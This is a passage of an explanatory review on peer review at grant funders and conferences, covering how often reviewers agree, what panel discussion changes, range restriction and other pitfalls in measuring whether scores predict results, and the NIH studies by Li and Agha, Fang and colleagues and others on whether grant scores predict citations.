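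Between 2023 and 2025, reviewers of the same paper disagreed about as much as before, so careless reviewing doesn't seem to be the cause. Papers' average ratings became more similar, and fewer papers got clearly high ones. Arbuzov and colleagues attribute most of the further drop in 2027 to the conference cutting its rating scale from six levels to four and its reviews from nearly four per paper to about three. Restoring the fourth review would take about 33,000 more reviews but raise the share of accepted papers that belong in the top 32% only from 58.5% to 60.8%.

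### What discussion adds

Huang used scores recorded after the authors had replied and the reviewers had seen one another's views, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Arbuzov and colleagues found that for papers still in contention in 2025, the correlation between two reviews rose from 0.15 before discussion to 0.33 afterwards. Reviewers who had first given lower ratings than the others often raised them, and very few ratings went down.

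The 2021 NeurIPS experiment suggests that reviewers' closer agreement after discussion is not an improvement. Discussion brought the members of each of its two committees closer together, but the correlation between the committees' average scores barely changed, from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after it.

In two studies, discussion did not make separate grant panels agree more with each other. Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that assessed the same 65 applications to the Academy of Finland. The panels' scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' earlier scores. Pier and colleagues set up four mock NIH panels with 42 reviewers in total and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement within panels rose from 0.09 before discussion to 0.67 in the final vote, but agreement between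 panels fell from 0.23 to −0.05.

One application, which Pier and colleagues call "Molloy", shows how this can happen. Before the meeting, the assigned reviewers' scores averaged 3.0 in each of two panels. In one panel, the reviewers had settled on 4 when the chair remarked that this was a very good score for work with such serious problems. All three changed to 5, a worse score, and the application finished with 50, compared with 30 in the other panel. Members of a panel work out together what a 4 means, and another panel may decide differently.

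The evidence that discussion increases disagreement between panels is weak, because it comes from twelve applications that at least two panels discussed, and the result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Taken with the Finnish and NeurIPS results, though, it is fairly strong evidence that discussion doesn't bring panels closer together. This also means that the roughly twenty votes behind an NIH score aren't independent opinions, so putting n = 20 into the Spearman–Brown formula would badly overstate the score's reliability.

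Discussion can still be useful if it corrects mistakes. Wang cites a study by Carpenter and colleagues (2015) in which discussion moved about one application in ten across a likely funding line, more often downward than upward. Nobody knows how many of those moves were right. Arbuzov and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of convergence by simulating ICLR's rating changes without giving reviewers any new information. Agreement rose, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7% in the 2025 data. Real discussions contain new information, and the experiment can't show whether that information is enough to offset the loss in accuracy.

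### Good and bad reasons to disagree

Lee argues that a funder may choose one reviewer for expertise in statistics and another for knowledge of the field, and that their scores should differ if a proposal is strong in one respect and weak in the other. In an extreme case, the Spearman–Brown formula would then give a panel's average score a reliability of zero when it was perfectly reliable. Suppose that a proposal's merit is the average of the quality of its methods and its importance, that the two are unrelated, and that every panel has one specialist who judges methods perfectly and one who judges importance perfectly. The two specialists' scores wouldn't correlate at all, yet any two panels would produce identical averages.

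If something like this were common, whole panels would agree better than the formula predicts from single reviewers. The NSF data allow a rough check. If reviewers were interchangeable, the single-reviewer figures imply that the average scores from two groups of four would correlate at 0.57 in chemical dynamics, 0.65 in solid-state physics and 0.70 in economics. Cole and his colleagues observed 0.60, 0.62 and 0.66, so the reviewers in those three fields behaved much as interchangeable ones would.

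Lee's other argument, which is harder to test, is that reviewers may agree that novelty matters but disagree about whether a proposal is novel. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn similarly observed that scientists can all value accuracy and still differ over which theory is more accurate. Asking about one quality at a time didn't produce agreement at the Australian Research Council, where the single-reviewer reliability was only 0.17 for originality and 0.15 for methodology. Lee leaves open how much of this disagreement is reasonable, and accepts that even reasonable disagreement makes an applicant's result depend on which reviewers are chosen.

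The largest study of the causes of disagreement is *Why do reviewers disagree?* by Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), which covers 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. They measured how far each score was from the average for its application. Stable habits of individual reviewers explained only 3.1% of the variation in that distance. The application explained 24.1%, so some applications divide reviewers much more than others. Over half of the variation had no identifiable source. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

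Replacing or retraining the most erratic reviewers would therefore achieve little. Hesselberg and colleagues think clearer criteria, structured review forms and applications that leave less room for interpretation would help more, but they still expect only small improvements. Averaging the scores of more independent reviewers is a surer way to improve reliability, but it is expensive. Earlier studies cited by Hesselberg and colleagues put the reliability of a single reviewer at 0.17 to 0.37. They calculate from these figures that a funder would need between 6 and 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

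## Why the accuracy of selection is hard to measure

Agreement between panels limits how well their scores can predict results, but it doesn't show how well the scores actually predict them. The obvious test is to correlate old scores with later results. Depending on whose results are included, this can understate a good panel's predictive validity by half, or make a panel with no foresight appear to have some.

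### Rejected proposals have no results

A funder has scores for every proposal but results only for the ones it funded. Those all scored well, so their scores differ little, and a correlation shrinks when one of the two quantities barely varies. This is range restriction. If r is the correlation across all proposals, and u is the standard deviation of scores among funded proposals divided by the standard deviation among all of them, the correlation among funded proposals is

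r' = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

When scores and outcomes are measured in standard deviations, each outcome is r times the score, plus noise with a variance of 1 − r². Funding only the high scorers shrinks the standard deviation of scores from 1 to u but doesn't change the slope r or the noise, so the variance of outcomes becomes r²u² + 1 − r². The correlation is the slope times the standard deviation of scores, divided by the standard deviation of outcomes, so among those funded it is ru/√(r²u² + 1 − r²).

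If scores follow a bell curve and the funder takes the top 20%, the standard deviation of scores among funded proposals is 0.47 times that among all proposals (u = 0.47). If the true correlation between scores and outcomes is 0.30, the correlation among funded proposals is 0.14/0.96, or about 0.15.

| Correlation across all proposals | Within the top half | Within the top 20% | Within the top 13% |
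|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

A study needs about 85 projects for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30 at the usual significance level, but about 370 if studying only a narrow range of scores has cut the correlation to 0.15. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) covered only grants at the 20th percentile or better. Scores can be weakly related to productivity in that range and still work fairly well across the whole pool, though the weak relationship may be the one that matters to an agency whose hard choices are all in that range.

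An analyst who knows u can reverse the formula to estimate the correlation for the whole pool, but this magnifies the uncertainty as well as the correlation. If 100 grants from the top 20% show a correlation of 0.15, the true correlation for the whole pool could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6. The correction also assumes that the relationship follows a straight line, with the same scatter at every score. *Predictive validities* (2009), a critique of research on the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, warns that the corrected figure can be too high when such assumptions fail. It can also be too low. If a panel could identify the worse half of proposals perfectly but couldn't rank the rest, the correlation among funded proposals would be zero, and so would the corrected figure.

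Lindner and Nakamura (2015), who both worked at the NIH's Center for Scientific Review, found further problems with the agency's data in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*. The few applications funded despite slightly worse scores are not a random sample of applications with such scores, because officials picked them for some other reason. Institutes also negotiate with applicants over problems the reviewers raised, so the project carried out may differ from the one that was scored.

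Funding proposals out of score order can distort estimates of a panel's accuracy more than the lack of outcomes for unfunded proposals does. Suppose officials give equal weight to the panel's score and their own opinion of each proposal, and fund the top 20% on the total. Suppose also that the score and the opinion each correlate at 0.30 with outcomes across all proposals, but are unrelated to each other. Among the funded proposals, the panel's score correlates with outcomes at only 0.09, because proposals with mediocre scores were funded only if the officials thought highly of them. The standard correction for range restriction raises this only to 0.12, because the funded proposals' scores vary widely enough that the formula treats them as a nearly complete sample. *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (2017) shows the same problem with simulated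 students. The correlation between their scores and later performance depended as much on the admissions process as on any real connection. The NIH has now told its institutes not to rely on paylines (score cutoffs for funding), so its future data will probably be harder to interpret than its past data.

The proposals missing from a study are sometimes the most relevant to its question. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* had outcomes for only 227 of 2,063 applications to the American Institute of Biological Sciences, and found no link between disagreement and citations. Wang points out that applications with one enthusiastic reviewer and several doubtful ones were the most likely to fall below the funding line, and so to be missing from the 227.

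### The effect of the money

Including rejected applicants removes the range restriction but can make a panel look more accurate than it is. Grants pay for staff and equipment, so funded applicants should produce more than rejected ones even if the funder chose them at random. Suppose a panel's scores don't predict output at all, it funds the top 20%, and a grant raises a researcher's output by half a standard deviation. The scores will then correlate with output at about 0.14 across all applicants. That is close to the 0.15 that a study of funded grants alone could find for a panel with real predictive ability.

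Economists try to isolate the effect of funding by comparing applicants just above the funding line with those just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. These applicants have nearly equal scores, and which side they fall on is largely luck, so any jump in results at the line is probably due to the grant. Jacob and Lefgren used this method on NIH applicants in 2011 and found that a grant led to only about one additional publication over the next five years.

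*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared narrow winners and narrow losers in a Dutch grant programme for researchers who had recently finished their PhDs. Of the narrow winners, 26% later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the narrow losers, partly because more of the winners applied for one (59% versus 40%). After eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in research money on average, not counting the first grant. That was 40% of the gap between the best-ranked and worst-ranked applicants. Judging the panel by its winners' later funding would therefore overstate its foresight, because its own decision helped them attract that money.

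The size of this effect varies. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* pooled 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Overall, 26% of early winners and 15% of early losers won a later grant from the same funder. Among applicants near the funding cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%, so most of the overall 11-point gap probably reflected differences between the applicants rather than the effect of the first grant.

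Comparisons of narrow winners and narrow losers can also mislead when some of the losers drop out of the data. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, followed junior scientists who applied for the NIH's standard project grant between 1990 and 2005. Over the next five years, 16.1% of the papers by those who narrowly missed out were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% for those who narrowly won. However, this counted only scientists who kept applying to the NIH or receiving its money, and a near miss raised the chance of permanently leaving the NIH system by about 12.6 percentage points. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues removed weak performers from the winning group until both groups had lost the same share, and the losers still did better. They suggested that failure had taught the losers something or strengthened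 their resolve.

The apparent benefit of failure probably comes mostly from which researchers apply again. The six-funder study suggests that losers may reapply only if their work is going well, while winners reapply either way. Removing weak winners can't fully correct for this, because there may not be enough highly cited winners to match the losers who returned. When the study counted everyone near the funding line, whether or not they reapplied, winners and losers had about the same citation rates. One of its referees also noted that the losers' advantage seemed to come from only one of the six funders, the Austrian Science Fund.

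These jumps at the funding line can't show whether a panel chose well, because applicants just above and just below it had almost the same score. Evidence about selection has to come from the slope, meaning whether applicants with better scores do better later, apart from any effect of the grant. Bol and colleagues found that higher-ranked applicants had more publications and citations after the competition, with no jump at the line. But the slope was the same before the competition, so the panels may have learned most of what they knew from the applicants' publication lists. These results are also about people rather than ideas, since a rejected researcher's later papers may have nothing to do with the rejected proposal.

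### Citations as a measure of value

Boudreau notes that the published experiments on working review systems do not measure true scientific quality. Studies of outcomes mostly use citations, which Wang and colleagues call "an imperfect proxy at best".

Suppose the value of research correlates at 0.30 with panel scores and at 0.5 with citations. If the errors in citations as a measure of value are unrelated to the scores, scores will correlate with citations at 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15. If only the top-scoring 20% of applications are funded, the correlation among funded grants falls to 0.07, and detecting a correlation that small takes about 1,600 grants. A study of a few hundred funded grants that finds no correlation is therefore weak evidence that the panel couldn't identify good research.

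The errors may also be related to the scores, which can make a panel look better than it is. If reviewers and later readers both favour famous laboratories or fashionable subjects, scores will predict citations better than they predict value. Selection can also cause citations. Nintil describes a 2015 study of computer science conferences by Weiner and colleagues, in which papers that won a "best paper" award had a 72% to 87% chance of being cited more than a random paper from the same conference. People in the field know which papers won and may read and cite them for that reason, so the result may overstate how well the judges chose. Grant scores are less exposed to this problem because the NIH doesn't publish them.

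Citations also take years to arrive, and the length of follow-up can change the result. In the six-funder study, the apparent advantage of narrow losers showed up among researchers who reapplied after five years, but not for any funder when the interval was ten. A referee suggested that early counts might mislead because many funders require early-career winners to start a new line of research, which other scientists may take a while to notice. Short follow-ups therefore tend to undervalue panels that pick unfamiliar work, and they make commercial results even harder to assess. Li and Agha, whose NIH study Nintil quotes, expected the long delay between grants and patents to make their estimates of how well scores predict patents too low.

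### What would have happened anyway

Even a perfect measure of each project's value would leave out the funder's counterfactual impact, which is the value that would not have existed without the grant. Suppose one project is worth 10 and would have found money elsewhere, while another is worth 4 and would never have started. Funding the first adds nothing and funding the second adds 4, yet a panel that prefers the first will look more accurate when its scores are compared with results. Measured results will overstate a funder's impact whenever some of its winners would have been funded anyway. If the applicants with the best scores are also the best at finding other money, scores will predict success better than they predict impact. Nobody can directly observe a grant's impact on a single project, because the project either gets the grant or doesn't.

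Near-the-line comparisons estimate this difference on average, but only for borderline applicants, and the result is easy to misinterpret. The grants in the study by Wang and colleagues averaged $1.3 million over five years. Yet the narrow losers who stayed in the system received only $0.27 million less from the NIH over the next five years than the narrow winners did, because many of them won other NIH grants. The comparison therefore shows the effect of roughly $0.27 million and understates what $1.3 million can achieve. Jacob and Lefgren likewise thought that money from other sources made their estimate too low. The smaller difference is still the right one for measuring what the NIH's decision changed for these applicants, because the later grants are part of what happened to those who missed the first one.

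### Why small samples say little

When a few projects hold most of the value, a comparison of two groups' averages depends on which group happens to contain them. The standard deviation of citations in Li and Agha's NIH data is about twice the mean, so the average of 25 grants has a standard error of about 40% of the mean. If a panel's favourites received 50% more citations than randomly chosen grants, a study would need about 240 grants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The problem is far worse for start-ups: with the lognormal distribution that fits Y Combinator's companies, the average of 1,000 companies still has a standard error of about five times the mean.

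Most small samples of projects contain no giant successes, so they understate both the average outcome and the advantage of a good selector. Occasionally a small sample does contain one and greatly overstates them. Taking logarithms of the outcomes makes the results much steadier, but it gives more weight to differences among ordinary projects and less to the extreme successes that a funder may care about most.

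Leaving out the extremes has the same drawback. An earlier study of the 227 biology grants dropped the most cited one as an outlier, and Nintil objects that "impactful science" is all about such cases. The top 1% of a sample that size is only about two grants, so any conclusion about whether the panels could recognise exceptional work depends on about two scores.

### Chance among the same candidates

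A selector's record means little without a base rate, and a base rate from the wrong group can make almost any selector look skilled. In Wang and colleagues' study of NIH grant applicants, 13.3% of the narrow winners' papers reached the top 5% in their field, more than two and a half times the average for all papers. But the narrow losers did at least as well, so the figure mainly shows that people who apply for these grants write highly cited papers, rather than that the NIH's panels chose well.

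*Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) measured how large this error can be. Gracia has a financial interest in Loxyn, a French company that sells lists of research topics it expects to grow. Each year, the method behind the lists uses PubMed, a database of about 40 million biomedical records, to pick 20 topics. A topic counts as a "champion" if its yearly number of records at least triples within three years and reaches 100, and as a failure if that number falls by 30% or more.

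From 2017 to 2022, the method's 120 picks included 85 champions and 3 failures. A random draw of 120 from all the topics in the database would have included 1.8 champions on average, so the method appears to be 47 times better than chance. But the method first narrows the topics to a list of candidates, and a random draw of 120 from that list would have included 26.7 champions on average. Its final choices were only 3.2 times better than that. The comparison with the whole database is fair for judging the whole system, but most of the apparent skill comes from drawing up the list of candidates.

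Trying many methods and reporting only the best one also inflates a track record. To measure this effect, Gracia shuffled the verdicts 20,000 times and each time kept the best result from all the methods tried. The highest count in any shuffle was 47 champions, well above the 26.7 expected from one random draw but well below 85.

Those 85 champions are still weak evidence that the method can see ahead, because its developer already knew which topics had grown and has published neither the full method nor the list of candidates. The more useful contribution is a protocol for future tests. It fixes four things before anyone can know the results:

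- the date on which the information stops
- the list of candidates
- the rule for judging success
- the comparison with chance among those candidates

Gracia has sealed six lists of 20 topics by recording digital fingerprints of them in the Bitcoin blockchain, so that any later change can be detected. Only two of the six test exactly the method that found the 85 champions. Results are due in early 2029 for one and early 2030 for the other. If the method performs as well as its past record, about 14 of the 20 topics on each list should be champions, compared with between 4 and 5 by chance. The fingerprints prove only that the lists existed on a certain date. The first of those two lists also dates from 15 months after its information cut-off, when much of the later literature was already available.

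The same paper applies the test to eight research funders, using the 20 candidate topics that appeared in the most grants from each funder each year. Between 20.8% and 35.8% of these became champions, compared with 22.3% by chance and 70.8% for Loxyn's method. These figures are weak evidence of how well the funders choose, because funders don't aim to make a subject's literature grow, and a grant counted only if its text contained the exact name of the topic. Funders may also have backed topics too early to score well. The NIH had already funded 56 of the method's 63 distinct champions before the method first listed them, with a median lead of nearly five years. A topic that has already grown may not triple again in the next three years.

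### What a funder can record

A funder can avoid some of these problems by writing down what it expects. Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, began recording numerical forecasts about its grants in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. A typical entry gives a 70% chance that the recipient will have staff in two more countries by a certain date.

Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reports that staff had made 2,850 of these forecasts by March 2022. Of the 1,345 that were due, they had judged 743 true or false. The Brier score was 0.217. This score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.250.

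The forecasts were mostly well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as staff said they would. Predictions made with more than 90% confidence were the exception. They came true only slightly more than half the time, though there were just eight of them. The forecasts were weaker on resolution, the ability to separate events that will happen from those that won't, scoring 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. That is equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.38 between forecasts and results, the measure used for panels. Prieto says most forecasts took seconds or minutes to make, so more effort might have improved them.

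That is a respectable correlation, but it doesn't measure how well Open Philanthropy chooses grants. The forecasts cover only grants it made, and many concern near-term events such as hiring rather than the value of the work. Staff usually chose their own questions and later judged their own answers. The 602 forecasts that came due but received no true-or-false verdict may also differ from the rest.

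GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) describes a smaller exercise at a charity evaluator, which had results for 198 of its 660 forecasts. Events that its researchers thought unlikely happened somewhat more often than they expected, and likely ones somewhat less often. Some forecasts came due before GiveWell had done the analysis needed to judge them. For example, it gave a 60% chance that a water treatment programme would reach a certain cost-effectiveness by April 2023, but it hadn't updated its cost-effectiveness estimate by then. Vague wording is a worse problem over longer periods. Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) looked for lessons in old forecasts that reached ten or more years ahead and found that many were too imprecise to judge.

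Funders can also track the applicants they turn down. The six-funder study matched about 95% of its applicants to publication records, so this is feasible on a large scale. Following the rejected projects themselves is harder, because someone has to find out whether the work went ahead and who paid for it. Even for finished papers, Wang could verify later citations for only 69.8% of conference rejections. If the missing papers did worse than the others, the rejected group looks better than it was, which understates the reviewers' accuracy.

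Random assignment near the funding line would remove most of the doubt about the effect of the money, because the winners and losers would differ only by chance. It would be a poor test of the scores, since all the proposals in the draw would have similar ones. Testing the scores requires making some awards at random from the whole pool, including proposals that the panel disliked. *Predictive validities* recommends a similarly unselected intake for testing admissions exams. In reply to ethical objections, it says that turning people away on the basis of an exam with low validity also raises ethical questions.

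In such a sample, every score range would have results and every project would have a grant, so neither range restriction nor the effect of winning would distort the correlation. If scores correlate at 0.30 with value but at 0.15 with citations, about 350 random awards would give an 80% chance of detecting the correlation with citations. That is roughly 4% of the research project grants the NIH awarded in fiscal 2025.

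## Whether grant scores predict what the research produces

Most tests of grant scores have had to use only the proposals that panels rated highly enough to fund. The largest such sample is the NIH's record of R01s, its standard project grants, and two teams have drawn nearly opposite conclusions from it.

In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha published an analysis of 137,215 R01 grants that the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008. They counted the papers that acknowledged each grant within five years, the citations to those papers up to 2013, and the patents that acknowledged the grant or cited its papers. Among applicants with similar records, a score one standard deviation worse (about ten percentile points) was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers and 14% fewer patents.

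A year later, Fang and colleagues analysed the 102,740 of these grants that had scored at the 20th percentile or better, because NIH institutes seldom fund applications with much worse scores. They accepted that panels could predict citations to some extent over the full range of scores, but said the scores discriminated poorly among strong applications. *Research Funding*, a 2016 article in favour of lotteries, cites their analysis as showing that the panels were "scarcely superior" to chance.

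### What panels know beyond the CV

A panel could produce Li and Agha's result without reading the proposals, by favouring applicants who already publish a lot. To test for this, Li and Agha added groups of control variables one at a time.

Without controls, a score ten points worse was associated with 18.6% fewer citations. Among grants that the same panel reviewed in the same year, the gap was 19.6%. It fell to 15.2% with controls for the applicant's recent papers and citations, and to 14.8% with further controls for degrees, career stage, earlier NIH grants, institution, gender and ethnicity. So about a quarter of the association came from the applicant's record, mostly publications, and the rest from something else that the reviewers saw. The association was about as strong for applicants who had never held an NIH grant as for those who had, which is hard to explain by fame. Reviewers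 may still have known things about an applicant that databases don't record, such as how well the laboratory is run.

Fang and colleagues suggested that the association between scores and citations could also arise without any foresight by reviewers. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while funding lines became stricter, so recent grants tended to have both better scores and more citations. Li and Agha avoided this problem by comparing grants within the same panel and year.

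The association between scores and output could also come from grants that missed the funding line but received money anyway. These often start late and with reduced budgets, which could lower their output. Fang and colleagues cite a government audit that found such exceptions made up 13% of the R01s funded in fiscal years 2003 to 2007. Li and Agha put the share below 3%, and expected exceptions to weaken the association, since officials make them for projects they find promising. To check, they looked only at grants that scored at the 15th percentile or better, a range in which the NIH funded almost 93% of applications. In that range, each percentile point worse went with 2.9% fewer citations, compared with 1.6% across the whole sample, so exceptions can't be the main source of the association.

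### One correlation, two descriptions

The two papers agree more closely than their conclusions suggest. In the regression that Fang and colleagues ran, grants received 9.6 fewer citations on average for each percentile point worse they scored. A grant at the 5th percentile would therefore collect 96 more citations than one at the 15th, or about a third of the 291 that the average R01 received. Yet the score accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in citations, a correlation of 0.09. Citations for grants with the same score have a standard deviation of about 600, so a gap of 96 is easy to miss in any one comparison.

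Li and Agha's full sample gives almost the same correlation. In their linear regression without controls, a score one point worse was associated with 5.3 fewer citations. Given their standard deviations of 10.2 points and 574 citations, this is also a correlation of 0.09. They reported the difference between averages, while Fang and colleagues reported how often the score correctly predicted an individual case.

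Fang and colleagues calculated that percentile scores had an AUC of 0.54 for distinguishing the more cited half of the grants from the less cited half. They also calculated that if only half of the grants were funded, one from the more cited half would have a 58% chance of being funded. That figure looks too high, since the average percentile scores of the two halves, 9.2 and 9.9, imply about 53%. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, percentile zero, 17% produced no citations.

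With an AUC of 0.54, the scores predict only slightly better than chance, which is bad for an applicant with one proposal at stake. An agency that awards thousands of grants has more reason to care about the average result. If the NIH could fund half of the applications in the top 20 percentiles, funding the half with the best scores would yield about 48 more citations per grant than choosing at random, or roughly 15% more. This assumes that the slope of citations against scores is the same across that range and that the year of award doesn't explain any of it.

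In *What does peer review know?*, Clancy guesses that the two papers reached different results because Fang and colleagues modelled raw citation counts, while Li and Agha estimated percentage differences. A few very highly cited grants can dominate an analysis of raw counts. This difference in method explains some of the disagreement. If citations per grant follow the lognormal distribution that fitted them earlier (s = 1.3), Li and Agha's unadjusted result implies a correlation of about 0.16 between the score and the logarithm of citations, which is nearly double 0.09 but still weak.

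The AUC is probably low, at 0.54, because dividing the grants at the median hides the kind of success that the scores predict best. Taking logarithms can't explain the low AUC, because it doesn't change which grants are in the more cited half and so leaves the AUC the same.

### Where the scores are most informative

Fang and colleagues counted any grant with at least 128 citations as a success, so one with 130 counted the same as one with 10,000. Li and Agha found that scores predicted rare successes better than common ones. A score ten points worse was associated with 16% fewer papers in the top 5% by citations among those published that year, 19% fewer in the top 1% and 22% fewer in the top 0.1%.

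The panels showed no similar ability to predict which grants would lead to rarely cited papers. Grants with better scores produced slightly more papers in the less cited half, and scores had no clear relationship with the number of papers in the bottom 20%. This doesn't contradict Boudreau's conclusion about filtering out bad submissions, because the panels had already rejected the applications they thought weakest.

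The scores were also most informative near the top of the ranking. After adjustment for field and applicant, a grant near percentile zero produced 0.05 more papers in the top 0.1% than one at the 10th percentile. That difference equals the average number of such papers per grant. Between the 20th and 30th percentiles, the difference was 0.0004. Clancy doesn't think doubling the odds of a hit is very impressive, and writes that an accurate panel might have raised them something like tenfold.

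Fang and colleagues likewise found that grants at the 2nd percentile or better had significantly more citations than those with worse scores. From the 3rd percentile to the 20th they found no significant difference between neighbouring scores, and concluded that the panels' foresight didn't extend to this range. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because even a steady decline to the 20th percentile would usually produce no significant difference between neighbouring scores. Each percentile point contains about 5,000 grants, so the difference between two neighbouring averages has a standard error of about 12 citations, while the average step from one point to the next is less than 10.

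Grants with better scores may therefore well produce slightly better results across that range, but an official can learn almost nothing from a difference of one or two points. In Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*, Jeremy Berg, the former institute director, compared reviewing to picking stocks and noted "a lot of scatter at every score".

Among the roughly 1% of funded grants that had scored worse than the 50th percentile, worse scores went with more citations. Li and Agha suggest that officials who overrule a panel so drastically have usually noticed something the panel missed, and Nintil agrees that these decisions worked out well. This is somewhat encouraging for the NIH's new policy of giving officials more discretion, but the officials in the data used their discretion very rarely, and choosing a few exceptions is a different task from choosing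 most of the awards.

These results bear on the NIH's proposal to show officials broad bands instead of scores. Suppose the agency funds 13% of applications, all from the top quarter. If it follows the scores, the average winner will be at about percentile 6.5. If its choices within that quarter are no better than random, the average will be 12.5. That six-point difference corresponds to about 9% fewer citations by Li and Agha's overall estimate, and about 16% fewer by their estimate for the best-scored grants. Officials could still use the critiques, so the loss could be smaller.

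The old estimates may no longer hold. The panels in the data mostly scored in steps of 0.1 from 1.0 to 5.0, while today's reviewers use whole numbers from 1 to 9. Competition is also tougher. If DrugMonkey is right that near-automatic funding now stops at the 4th percentile, the cutoff has moved toward the part of the ranking where score differences used to matter most.

### Smaller studies and results per dollar

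Before Li and Agha's study, most studies at individual NIH institutes had found little evidence that scores predict research output. Fang and colleagues cite an analysis of just over 400 grant renewals at the National Institute of General Medical Sciences that found no correlation between scores and publications. If the true correlation were 0.09, a study of that size would fail to detect it more than half the time.

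In *Percentile ranking and citation impact of a large cohort*, Danthi, Wu and Lauer (2014) followed 1,492 heart research grants from the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute (NHLBI) and found no association between percentile scores and citations. This result is harder to attribute to a small sample, because a sample of this size should detect a correlation of 0.09 more than nine times in ten. These panels may have been worse than average at forecasting, or their scores may have covered a narrower range than in the NIH data as a whole.

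A larger study of grants from the same institute did find a link. *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* (2015) covered 6,873 heart research grants awarded between 1980 and 2011 and counted the resulting articles that had more citations than 90% of articles of the same topic, type and year. Of the 62,468 articles the grants led to, 22% reached that level, compared with the 10% expected of an average set. Grants with better scores tended to produce somewhat more of these articles, but the AUC was only 0.52, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

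Grants with better scores also had larger budgets, and the number of top articles per million dollars had no association with the score. The study correctly concludes that much of the apparent conflict in this literature comes from researchers asking different questions. But when Li and Agha controlled for the size of the award, their estimate for citations didn't change, so money alone doesn't explain why high-scoring grants do better. The per-dollar comparison also assumes that a grant twice as large should produce twice as much. If extra money buys less than that, the comparison makes larger grants look worse, and here the larger grants had the better scores. Still, output per dollar matters to an agency with a fixed budget. If the projects it rates highest cost more in proportion to what they produce, it could get as many top articles by funding a larger number of cheaper ones.

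*The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* (Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014) found that scores accounted for 44% of the variation in citations, after adjusting for the age of the papers, which at first seems a much stronger signal. The study followed the same 227 grants, reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences, in which disagreement between reviewers showed no link with citations.

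That figure describes averages, because Gallo and colleagues grouped the projects by score and fitted a line through the mean citations of the 21 groups. Averaging removes most of the differences in citations between projects with the same score, and those differences make individual projects hard to predict. They also compared all the projects that scored better than 1.8 (on a scale where 1.0 is best) with the rest. The test statistic from that comparison corresponds to a correlation of about 0.18 (margin of error roughly 0.05 to 0.30), or 3% of the variation.

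The most cited project, which was removed as an outlier, had a score of 1.3, so keeping it would have made the panels look better at predicting citations. Even without it, 30% of the projects accounted for 89% of the citations.

| Study | Grants | Outcome | Link with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Agha | 137,215 | Citations | Correlation 0.09; 15% fewer for ten points worse, after controls |
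| Fang and colleagues | 102,740, 20th percentile or better | Citations | Correlation 0.09; AUC 0.54 |
| *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* | 6,873 | Top-10% articles | AUC 0.52; no link per dollar |
| Danthi and colleagues | 1,492 | Citations | None found |
| Gallo and colleagues | 227 | Age-adjusted citations | Correlation about 0.18 |

All five studies cover only funded grants, which makes their correlations smaller than they would be across all applications. The standard correction for this range restriction would raise a correlation of 0.09 among the top 20% to about 0.19. This estimate is rough because the NIH's scores were more informative at some points in the ranking than at others.

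### What the 2009 stimulus grants produced

The American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, the stimulus package that Congress passed in February 2009, gave the NIH an extra $10.4 billion to spend within two years. The agency used part of it to fund applications that panels had reviewed favourably but that had missed the funding line. According to NIH figures, it funded 3,869 of them in fiscal 2009, at a cost of $1.41 billion. This gave researchers a rare chance to see what a large group of projects that would normally have gone unfunded produced.

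Park, Lee and Kim (2014), in *Project Selection in NIH*, compared 2,790 of these stimulus projects with 9,866 that the NIH had funded in the ordinary way under the same calls for applications. They measured impact by the citations to each project's most cited paper. The stimulus projects had 9.9% fewer citations, or 13.8% fewer per dollar. About 4% of them produced a paper among the 5% most cited in the sample, compared with 7% of ordinary projects. Within the same call, stimulus projects were no more likely to end without any publication.

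Many stimulus projects started later than the ordinary ones, so they had less time to publish. When Park and colleagues kept only projects that began between May and September 2009, the gap in citations widened to between 14% and 19%.

This gap is about the size Li and Agha's estimate would predict. The NHLBI, for example, planned to spend stimulus money on applications from just past the 15th percentile to the 25th. On average, these would score about 12.5 percentile points worse than the applications it funded in the ordinary way, which by Li and Agha's estimate implies 18% fewer citations. The match is encouraging but not exact, because the two studies used different citation measures and covered different years.

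Park and colleagues also found that the gap nearly disappeared when they controlled for features of the project and its investigators, such as team size, past grants and the institution's record. They took this to mean that the NIH may have little insight beyond these features. But they measured team size by counting the different authors on the project's papers. Projects that publish more usually list more authors, so controlling for team size removes some of the success the comparison was meant to detect. Li and Agha controlled only for information from before the award, and most of the association they found remained.

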